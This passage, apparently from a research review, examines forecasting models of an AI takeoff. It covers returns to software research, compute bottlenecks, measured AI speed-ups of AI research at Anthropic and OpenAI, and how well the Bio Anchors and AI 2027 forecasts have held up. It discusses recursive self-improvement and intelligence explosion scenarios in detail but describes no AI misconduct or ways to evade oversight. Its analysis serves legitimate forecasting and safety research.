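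| Median date for a superhuman coder, April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon method | 2027 | 2027 | None given |
| Benchmark-and-gaps method | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Overall judgement | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

Switching methods changed each forecaster's median by at most a year, but medians differed by up to five years between forecasters. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, Schwarz attributes FutureSearch's later date to different views of what AI companies would have to do to develop superhuman coding. This evidence alone might suggest that form matters much less than parameters.

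But the two methods were too similar to show how much the model's form matters. The second contained the first, since one of its gaps was the growth of time horizons, and both used the same faulty code to model AI's help with research. Titotal also found that the curve the forecasters had fitted to RE-Bench scores was not used in the simulation. They had entered their own dates for when AI would match the best humans, which they said the curve had informed. Replacing the model in December 2025 moved the forecast date by years because the new equations dropped assumptions that both old methods shared.

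Comparing models from different research groups is somewhat better. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project reported that Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, with updated data, gave median dates for AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s, and that GATE gave 2034. These two models also overlap, because both estimate the computing power that AGI needs by comparison with the human brain.

### A rival equation for AI research

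All the takeoff models so far describe the state of AI software with a single quantity, such as its efficiency. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, use two. They picture possible improvements as apples on a tree. People can reach every apple but pick slowly. AI agents pick quickly, but only up to a certain height. If λ is the share of apples within the agents' reach, the share left on the tree is

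λ × e^(−*r*_H *x*_H − *r*_A *x*_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−*r*_H *x*_H).

Here *x*_H and *x*_A are the amounts spent on human and AI effort, and *r*_H and *r*_A are the rates at which each finds apples. The first term covers the low apples, which people and AI can both pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick.

Suppose people alone would halve the number of remaining apples every five years, and a new agent can reach half of those left. The agent clears its half almost at once, which amounts to five years of progress. People then go back to halving the remainder every five years, so AI has brought progress forward without permanently speeding it up. In a standard model where AI doubles the speed of research, the five-year gain would take five years to build up but would keep growing afterwards.

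A more capable agent can reach higher apples and produce another jump. To model self-improvement, Cunningham and Shetty let each generation's reach depend on how many apples people and AI have already picked. Suppose picking another 1% of all the apples lets the next agent reach 2% higher up the tree. Progress without human help sustains itself wherever that extra 2% of height holds more than 1% of the apples. A takeoff could therefore start in a dense part of the tree and stall in a sparse one. In the standard growth equation with a fixed *r*, AI that does all the research accelerates progress either at every level or at none.

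Cunningham and Shetty doubt that the AI Futures Model could reproduce some of this behaviour, because it represents software efficiency as a single number, which cannot show whether the easy improvements have already been made. If they are right, no setting of the model's 33 parameters would produce these one-off jumps, and a sensitivity analysis would not reveal that the jumps were missing.

The apple-picking model also has gaps. It leaves out AI that helps people pick faster and the computing power that experiments need. Cunningham and Shetty call the self-improving version a proof of concept. They modeled AI's reach on the agents of early 2026, which mostly found shallow improvements. In a public contest to train a small language model quickly, for example, a training method invented by people had cut the time by 21%, while two patches from AI systems saved about 1% each.

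The two forms predict different results for an experiment that an AI company could run cheaply. The company would have an agent improve code that only people had optimised, and then run the same agent again on the improved version. If only software efficiency matters, the second run should achieve almost as much as the first. If the agent has already found the improvements it is capable of finding, the second run should achieve very little, while a more capable agent or a human expert should still find improvements.

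## What evidence is there for the mechanisms themselves?

Nobody can compare a takeoff model with a real takeoff, but researchers can study the individual mechanisms that the models combine. A fast takeoff requires software research to produce enough improvement to sustain itself, and AI labour to be useful without many more chips. AI must also speed up real research, and capabilities must keep growing along the curves the modellers chose.

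### Returns to software research

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, progress accelerates when *r*, the returns to software research, exceeds 1. Tadepalli lists the published estimates:

| Field | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| AI models, by Tadepalli's own estimate | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision (two studies) | 1.2 and 1.26 | 0.4–3.6 and 0.73–2.09 |
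| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Several fields of software | None given | 1–4 |

Only the language-model range lies entirely above the tipping point of 1. Language models are also the most relevant field, which is some reason to lean towards acceleration. But chess and computer vision have longer public records, and their estimates fall on both sides of 1.

Researchers usually calculate *r* by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) assume that efficiency and effort both triple every year, which makes *r* equal to 1. Neither growth rate is well measured. For pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, they cite one study that found yearly efficiency gains of 1.5-fold in small models and 2.5-fold in the largest. Estimates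 for the whole development process are 3.5-fold and 10-fold. If research effort triples each year, these four rates give an *r* of 0.37, 0.83, 1.1 and 2.1.

Values for the leading companies are hard to get because the companies don't publish most of the necessary figures. Outside estimates of the computing power used to train new models have been uncertain since 2024. Public headcounts mix researchers with other staff. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what companies spend on running AI for their own research. That gap is becoming more important. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

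The formula also fails under such rapid change because it assumes both growth rates are steady. If research effort suddenly began to grow twice as fast, efficiency growth would take time to respond, so the calculated *r* would at first fall by half even though the true returns had not changed.

Past returns may also overstate what software research can achieve without more chips. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained old model designs with and without later innovations, and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help more in larger training runs contributed a factor of 2,700, leaving only about a 2.6-fold gain that did not depend on scale. Developers limited to their 2012 chips would have benefited little from most of these innovations.

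Another possible explanation, from Cunningham and colleagues, is that developers looked for algorithms that work well at large scale because they expected to have more computing power every year. With a fixed stock of chips, they might have looked for different algorithms. The historical record can't settle this, because the leading developers have never had to go years without more chips.

### Can more researchers make up for a lack of chips?

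AI research needs both computing power to run experiments and people or AI systems to think of them. If the two can replace each other, a company with a million AI researchers could design its experiments so well that it needed to run only a few. If they can't, most of those researchers would have to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily AI companies can replace labour with computing power, using 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When wages rise relative to the price of computing power, a company that can easily make this substitution will buy much more computing power per employee. The elasticity of substitution is the percentage by which computing power per employee rises when the relative price of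 labour rises by 1%.

The estimate of 2.58 mentioned earlier, which means easy substitution, comes from counting all research computing. The estimate near zero, which means almost no substitution, comes from counting only how many experiments near the size of the largest models each company could run, because small experiments may be a poor guide to large models. The two estimates differ because computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, while a single experiment at the largest scale became more expensive.

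The difference is enormous in a takeoff. Suppose chips and researchers contribute equally to research at the start, and AI then multiplies research labour by 1,000 while the chips for experiments stay fixed. The standard formula with a constant elasticity gives these results:

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330 |
| 1 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 (no change) |

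If the elasticity is below 1, adding AI labour can raise research effort only up to a limit. Progress could then accelerate without more chips only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion. If the elasticity is above 1, the condition is again *r* > 1. If it is exactly 1, the threshold for *r* depends on labour's share of research spending. With a share of one third, in line with an estimate Tadepalli cites, *r* would have to exceed 3.

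The data are too weak to choose between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, the ratio a news outlet had reported for OpenAI in 2024. A later estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, is that OpenAI used nine times as much computing for experiments that year as for final training runs. A wrong ratio would distort the two estimates only if the true ratio changed over time, and it would distort the second more. That version controls for training computing, so if research computing is always a third of it, only changes in headcount are left to determine the result.

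Whitfill and Wu's first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing power differently. An estimate below 1, unlike one above it, implies a ceiling on research effort, yet they describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check they tried. A modeller therefore can't cite this study as proof that substitution is easy or that it is impossible.

A company could get much better evidence by giving randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive. As a cheap alternative, they suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

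### Does AI speed up research?

The best-known experiment on this question is a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, though it is now mainly of historical interest because AI has improved so much. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. For each task, the programmers predicted how long it would take with and without AI, and METR then randomly assigned whether they could use it.

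The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took them 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had saved them time, and put the reduction at 20%.

METR repeated the experiment in late 2025 with 57 programmers and got the speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 mentioned earlier. Besides the bias in who took part, the participants were selective about which tasks they submitted, and their reports of time spent were unreliable. As AI becomes more useful, fewer people will agree to work without it, so randomised trials will become harder to run at the time when modellers most need them.

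Most of the evidence from 2026 therefore comes from surveys and company records. Technical workers in a METR survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's staff reported about fourfold. There are several reasons why people might feel a larger speed-up than a stopwatch would show:

- Supervising an AI is less tiring than writing code, and people may judge time by effort.
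- People use AI for extra work that they would otherwise have skipped. If a chart would have taken four hours by hand and takes one with AI, that feels like a fourfold speed-up, but the chart may not have been worth four hours.
- A faster step speeds up a project only in proportion to the time it used to take. If coding takes a third of a project's time and AI makes it four times as fast, the whole project goes only 1.33 times as fast.

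Company records avoid the problem of self-assessment, but they mostly measure activity. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, AI agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, but running time is a poor measure of output. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown too. Agents did very little high-level planning, and people had to step in at least once in over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

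Success rates are closer to what the models need. In November, OpenAI published a second post, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, OpenAI estimated that agents now finish 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. The rate varied greatly with the kind of work, as agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). A project that needs both kinds of work still has to wait for people to do the inference coding.

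These rates also cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate. They could rise because researchers have learned which tasks to delegate, or stay flat because researchers have started delegating harder ones.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude, Anthropic's own model, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervised. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how far AI had taken over each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. AI at least collaborated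 on over 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously.

If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and everything else went at the old pace, the work as a whole would go 1.35 times as fast. The real speed-up could be higher, because AI also helps with most of the rest, or lower, because supervision takes time. The change may also have been less sudden than the jump from under 1% suggests, since many tasks could have been just below the threshold for "led" in February.

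Anthropic published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check the ratings of individual tasks. Some doubt remains even with access to confidential evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on evidence that Anthropic redacted from the published version, and describes much of that evidence as open to several interpretations.

Together, these sources make it very likely that AI now speeds up AI research. The size of the effect is still uncertain by a factor of two or three, which is enough to change the results of most takeoff models.

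### Have capabilities accelerated?

A flexible enough curve can fit any past record, so a good fit is weak evidence that the curve is right. Hold-out testing is stricter. The analyst fits each curve to only the earlier data, then measures how well it predicts the latest data.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight curves on four measures of AI capability. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The researchers fitted each curve to the earliest results and predicted the later ones, then added one more result and repeated this. They judged the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months.

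Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: METR's time horizon (on a logarithmic scale), Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, and an index of mathematical ability. Across these three, two straight lines predicted the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a set of machine learning tasks in which models get five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

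This is good evidence that progress in mathematics and programming sped up around 2024, but much weaker evidence about what kind of growth will follow. A pair of straight lines describes a single change of pace, while a hyperbola describes growth that keeps accelerating, and Epoch AI found that several accelerating curves predicted about as well as the best pair of lines. Nobody could have drawn that pair in early 2024, because reasoning models did not exist yet, and the next change of pace may be just as hard to foresee.

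Six months is also a short test for curves that modellers extend over years. The two curves in the earlier example, with constant and shrinking doubling times, both reach a time horizon of 8 hours in month 12. Six months later they predict 23 and 31 hours, a gap that a noisy test might miss, but they reach a time horizon of 125 working years almost three years apart.

### Time horizons depend on the kind of task

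Hold-out tests can't show whether a measure represents the work that matters. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that in early 2026, AI's time horizon on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas was about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, and possibly more than 100 times. Its author had expected it to be four times as long. It also estimates that the horizon on a random selection of tasks inside AI companies was a third to half as long as on METR's.

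AI does well on easily checked tasks because it can write its own tests and correct its mistakes until the program passes. In a Redwood researcher's trials, AI did what looked like three to twelve months' worth of useful work on each of two large software projects, though the code was low quality. On a hard AI research task, it made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress. It was bad at finding good ideas and spent most of its time on small adjustments.

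With a doubling time of four months, a factor of 20 equals 17 months of progress, and a factor of three equals about six months. The predicted date for AI that can do month-long tasks could move by nearly two years depending on which tasks the forecaster has in mind.

The exact factors are one researcher's rough estimates from trials on mostly undisclosed tasks. But even a much smaller difference would be a problem for Tadepalli's model, in which AI can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it. AI might manage a year-long rewrite of an existing program and still fail at an afternoon's work that requires choosing the right experiment. Redwood Research thinks that most research at AI companies is not easy to check, because it needs either expensive experiments or good judgement. If so, AI with a longer horizon on METR's tasks may automate less research than Tadepalli's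 formula implies.

Better tests could narrow this uncertainty, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

### From separate links to a takeoff

Cunningham and colleagues combined several of these links in a rough calculation. They measured capability with Epoch AI's index, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. If *r* is 1, progress becomes self-sustaining once each point raises research productivity by at least 15%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude did in February 2025. Even if Anthropic's staff were right about their fourfold speed-up, which Cunningham and colleagues doubt, research productivity would have risen by only 9% for each of those points.

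The conclusion that progress is not yet self-sustaining depends on *r*. If software efficiency grows 10-fold a year instead of threefold, *r* is 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%, so a gain of 9% would be enough. A twofold speed-up, the top of the range in METR's survey, would give only about 4% per point, which is below both thresholds. These averages may also understate the current effect, since each new point probably helps research more than the last.

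Multiplying the links together assumes that each stays the same when the others change. No study has tested this assumption, and there is reason to doubt it. Tadepalli's *r*, for example, is 1.07 if research effort includes only staff. It falls to 0.80 if effort also includes computing power for experiments, because effort measured that way has grown faster. The estimate of returns therefore depends on whether chips are a bottleneck, which is unresolved.

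The measurements also come from a much narrower range of conditions than a takeoff would produce. Staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year while their stock of chips grew as well. In a software intelligence explosion, AI labour might grow a thousandfold while the number of chips stayed the same, and returns that were stable over the smaller range could collapse over the larger one. For example, if training a model involved two processes that cost the same and AI could improve only one of them, making that process free would halve the total cost, but AI could then contribute nothing more until it learned to improve the other.

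Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. While it lasted, *r* could be above 1, researchers would be more productive and capability trends would bend upwards, just as at the start of a real takeoff. An AI company could look for early signs of which was happening by giving randomly chosen projects ten times as much AI labour as others, with the same computing power, and recording how long the extra progress continued.

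## How have earlier model forecasts compared with events?

Modellers have published forecasts since 2020, and some are now old enough to check. A forecast is a stricter test than a backcast, which runs the model over past dates, because nobody can tune a model to results that don't exist yet. No takeoff has happened, so the checks cover quantities that the models predicted on the way to takeoff, such as growth in computing power, test scores and the speed-up of research.

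### Biological anchors and Davidson's model

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train AGI, mainly by comparison with the human brain, and how quickly developers were approaching that amount. Her median date for AGI was 2053. Davidson's 2023 model added AI's help with research and brought the median forward to 2043. The date in its best-guess run was about 2040.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, finds that much of this held up. AI did improve mainly through more computing power, and spending and chip prices changed roughly as Cotra and Davidson expected. The big error was in algorithmic progress. Both assumed algorithms would become about 30% more efficient a year, but the measured rate was about 200%, a tripling each year.

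Cotra had warned that this part of the model had received the least work. The estimate came mostly from one study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. Cotra lengthened this to about 2.5 years, partly because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for AGI. Later research found that measured progress is much slower on easy tasks, where people have already made the obvious improvements, than on hard ones, and image classification was an easy task by then.

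A rough calculation shows how far each mistake shifted the forecast date for AGI. The best AI of 2020 was about twelve orders of magnitude of effective compute short of a typical estimate for AGI. Dividing that gap by the orders of magnitude gained each year gives the forecast number of years from 2020 to AGI.

| Assumption | Growth in effective compute | AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 3.6-fold a year | 2042 |
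| Algorithms improve as in the image study, with no adjustment | 4.7-fold | 2038 |
| Algorithms improve at the measured rate | 8.3-fold | 2033 |
| All inputs at their measured rates | 10.7-fold | 2032 |

Cotra's adjustment therefore cost about four years and the unrepresentative study another five. All the remaining errors together cost little more than one.

The growth rates in the table come from the retrospective, which draws on John Crox's 2025 update of Davidson's model. Crox's summary gives slightly different figures, with effective compute growing about 12-fold a year instead of the assumed 2.5-fold. Both accounts have algorithms tripling in efficiency each year, so their measured rates differ only in whether training compute grew 3.6-fold or about fourfold. The assumed rates differ more, probably because spending in Davidson's model speeds up partway through, so the average depends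 on which years one includes.

Crox's update moved the forecast date for full automation from about 2040 to about 2030. The new growth rates alone would have moved it to late 2034. Crox also cut the training requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² operations, reasoning that the AI of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. That percentage is a judgement that Crox acknowledges is hard to ground in data. With both changes, the central estimate was late 2028, and averaging over a range of scenarios gave 2030.

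The retrospective describes it as encouraging that correcting one or two inputs would have produced a forecast close to what people now expect. That match supports the assumption that effective compute drives capability. But it is almost no evidence for the feedback loop that would produce a takeoff, because the calculation in the table contains no feedback from AI to AI research and still gives a date within about two years of Crox's. And since AGI has not arrived, the forecast can be compared only with current opinion about when it will.

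The case also shows how easily critics can focus on the wrong input. Many attacked the comparisons with biology, one of which counted all the computation done by animal brains during evolution, but these hardly mattered because the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out. The blogger nostalgebraist noticed that the elaborate model depended on one or two inputs. He thought the main one was the continued fall in the price of computing, and mentioned algorithmic progress almost as an aside.

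Cotra let readers change the inputs, but the published distribution gave less than a 10% chance of AGI as early as the current median forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, said one cause was that the model used single values for important rates instead of distributions.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* made enough specific predictions for its writers to grade it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored each prediction by pace, where 1 means the world kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means it moved half as fast. They found that overall progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026, with more data, they raised this estimate to about 75%, which they called preliminary.

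The predictions behind the overall figure varied widely in accuracy. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, a gain less than a fifth as large as predicted. OpenAI's revenue reached an annual rate of about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion.

The overall score depends on how such results are combined. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average within categories first, which gave 58% to 66% depending on the method. Averaging all the individual predictions gave 75%, and their median was 84%. To see how such a gap can arise, suppose a scenario makes six predictions about data centres that each score 1 (exactly on pace), one about a benchmark that scores 0.2, and one about research speed that scores 0.3. The eight predictions average 0.81 and have a median of 1, while the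 three categories average 0.5. Grouping stops six closely related predictions from counting six times, but deciding which predictions belong together still takes judgment.

The choice matters because the forecasters used the grade to adjust the scenario's dates. *AI 2027* has takeoff lasting from the start to the end of 2027. Stretching the timeline from April 2025, when the scenario came out, gives these results:

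| Pace relative to the scenario | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 58% (lowest category average) | April 2028 | End of 2029 |
| 65% (headline figure) | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 75% (average of all predictions) | August 2027 | End of 2028 |
| 84% (median of all predictions) | May 2027 | Mid-2028 |

The forecast end of takeoff moves by about 18 months even when people agree about what happened in 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and allowing for this moved their own adjusted takeoff forecast to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

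A forecast's accuracy on a single metric can depend on which forecast curve and which tasks are compared. METR's time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the faulty curve that the group had circulated. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the scenario with OpenAI's and Google's reports on the length of tasks that AI completes in their own research. At 80% success, the scenario's time horizon was more than 110 times as long as either company's, which is over two years of progress at a doubling time of four months.

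A modeller could allow for a constant gap between test tasks and real work by requiring a longer horizon on the tests. It is harder to allow for a widening gap, and Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario implied.

Most of the graded predictions concern trends that would have continued whether or not AI sped up its own development. The prediction closest to the takeoff mechanism was how much AI would speed up software research. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded it as behind pace, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. Nobody had measured the speed-up directly, so the grade compares one estimate with another.

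Forecasts made soon afterwards instead underestimated progress. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that AI's time horizon at 50% success would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, up from five for a model released ten weeks earlier. The 95% interval was very wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, but in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) already considered the January forecast much too conservative.

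### METR's measurement at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026, was a larger surprise. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and analysed scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

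That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR said the lower figure could mean either that the index had understated the scores of Anthropic's earlier models or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the estimate had been about 1.7 before METR added Anthropic's recent internal models.

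METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. Since 80% of a 0.9 increase is about 0.7, AI alone would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast. The AI Futures Project used this figure, while Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

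The AI Futures Project had considered a figure this high even less likely. In August, even Kokotajlo's inputs gave it a chance of under 4%. Lifland and colleagues said at the time that they felt somewhat more confident because their modelling had improved.

The miss concerned how much AI helps before coding is fully automated, an estimate the group had lowered when it replaced the *AI 2027* model. Lifland and colleagues calculate that a 1.7-fold speed-up is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. On this measure, the old model, despite its known bugs, did better than its replacement. It may have been right for the wrong reasons, so one good match is weak evidence that a model's equations are correct.

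### Keeping only the runs that match

The forecasters updated the new model by filtering its runs, a procedure that statisticians call rejection sampling:

1. Draw a value for every input and run the model.
2. Find the speed-up that the run gives for November 2026.
3. Keep the run if the speed-up matches the estimate of 1.7, and reject it otherwise.
4. Repeat until enough runs remain, then tabulate only those.

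Keeping only the runs that match events is a simple way to apply Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on new evidence. Input values that often lead to a match become more common among the remaining runs. The modeller doesn't have to choose new inputs by hand, which removes one opportunity for tuning.

Before the update, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher, meaning AI that can replace a company's human researchers, before 2029. The filtered median of February 2027 is so early because AI's research taste in a typical surviving run already matched that of a median human researcher in September 2026, and automation then sped up progress further. The group's simpler methods gave later dates:

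| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Filtered AI Futures Model | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Research speed-up per point of the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's ratings of how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

These methods are not independent checks, since they rely mostly on METR's report and Anthropic's own records.

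If fewer than 4% of runs reach 1.7, then 10,000 runs leave fewer than 400. That is enough for a stable median, but all the remaining runs come from the tail of the original inputs. Modellers usually choose an input distribution by thinking about its middle and perhaps its 10th and 90th percentiles, then let a formula such as the log-normal fill in the rest. Few people check the extremes because they barely affect the main forecast, but the filtered forecast is based entirely on them.

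Suppose two kinds of run reach a speed-up of 1.7 in November. Gradual runs, which make up 2% of the total, had a speed-up of 1.2 in May, while steep runs, which make up 1%, had a speed-up of 1.1. If the amount above 1 keeps doubling at the same pace, the speed-up reaches eightfold after another 11 months in gradual runs and 7 months in steep ones. Two thirds of these runs are gradual, so the median wait is 11 months. If the modeller had chosen inputs with a slightly fatter tail, so that 4% of all runs were steep, the original forecast would have looked almost the same, but the median wait would be 7 months.

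The example also shows why a second condition slowed the real forecast. The AI Futures Project then kept only the runs that also had a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. Adding a second observation fixes the growth of the speed-up as well as its level, and most of the runs that met the first condition had been growing faster than that. In the example, the second condition removes every steep run, so it no longer matters whether they made up 1% or 4% of the total. Extra conditions can therefore make a filtered forecast less dependent on the tails, but each one leaves fewer runs and needs a trustworthy measurement.

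### How much should one surprise count?

Filtering on 1.7 by rejection sampling with a strict match treats that figure as correct, which amounts to assuming that METR would never report such a result if the true speed-up were lower. A more cautious approach is to estimate how likely that is. Suppose METR would report the result 60% of the time if AI were speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold, and 10% of the time if it were not. The likelihood ratio is then 6. Someone who initially gave a speed-up of at least 1.7-fold a 4% probability, or odds of 1 to 24, should move to odds of 6 to 24, a probability of 20%. If METR would report the result only 2% of the time when the speed-up was lower, the ratio is 30 and the probability rises to 56%.

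So the size of the update depends on how plausible the other explanations are. Tadepalli (2026) proposes one in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company has good reason to give its researchers more compute for experiments as they become more productive. Allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half, which would put the speed-up due to AI below about 1.45. The filter would then keep a less extreme set of runs.

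In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist suggests another explanation for Anthropic's faster progress. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it began training reasoning models on a large scale, and nobody attributed that to AI agents doing research. Anthropic's pace made a similar single jump in late 2025, which may have been the same change a year later. If so, Anthropic's pace should stay roughly constant, whereas a feedback loop from AI agents doing research should keep raising it.

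Reports from Anthropic's staff could help settle the question, but people interpret them in opposite ways. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much faster researchers must work if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress. Algorithms are only one source of progress, so they must improve two to three times as fast. Labour is only one of two roughly equal inputs to better algorithms, so it must rise by the square of that speedup, or four- to ninefold. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the figure today should be about tenfold. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported about twelvefold, which Cotra considers a surprisingly good match.

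Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks such figures are too high to believe. Under the same kind of model, even a sevenfold speed-up would mean that Anthropic would be better off losing 98% of its researchers than losing its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers about such trade-offs, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the latest AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a labour speed-up of about 1.3 and an overall speed-up of 1.10 to 1.12. Asking about trade-offs is better than asking researchers to estimate a speed-up directly, but these answers come from OpenAI rather than Anthropic and exclude whatever GPT-5.2 was already contributing. Tadepalli expects the true figure to be somewhat higher.

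Even if 1.7 is right, the surprise should reduce confidence in the model's equations as well as change its inputs. Suppose a forecaster gave 70% weight to the model being roughly right and 30% to its missing something important, and that a speed-up of 1.7 had a 4% chance in the first case and a 20% chance in the second. Once the speed-up is confirmed, the weight on the model falls to 32%. The forecaster should give the February 2027 median the same weight, because it assumes that the model is right.

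The first explanation the AI Futures Project lists is that coding by AI that can't quite replace a company's programmers may speed up research more than the model's equations allow. If so, a high speed-up does not require AI to be as close to full automation as the surviving runs imply. Filtering the runs would then make the forecast date earlier because of an error in the model's structure.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow. Better AI had added much more research labour than Davidson expected, and the pace of progress had roughly doubled without running short of computing power. This is evidence against computing power already being a tight bottleneck, though it could become one later. Davidson adds that anyone who doubts that AI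 caused the acceleration must explain it some other way, for instance by concluding that ordinary research effort produces more progress than they had thought.

METR's report contains no evidence on how quickly AI that is superhuman at AI research would become superhuman at everything else. Tadepalli points out that many people who expect slow progress think this step will take a long time because it requires data from outside AI research. The AI Futures Project nevertheless gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the forecasts should move earlier, but put the chance of even a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also questioned why anyone's view should depend so much on the exact points in one graph.

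The filtered forecast will soon be testable too. In the earlier example, AI's speed-up would reach about 2.3 by February 2027 in gradual runs and 2.9 in steep ones. A new measurement as imprecise as METR's could not distinguish between those values, but a result near 1.3 would be strong evidence against both.

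## Can expert forecasts validate a simulation?

Without a real takeoff to check a simulation against, modellers often compare its output with expert forecasts. Experts may know about obstacles that the equations leave out, and a model that contradicts nearly everyone who has studied the subject is more likely to contain a mistake. But agreement supports a model only if the experts formed their views independently of it and tend to be right about such things.

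### When agreement is guaranteed

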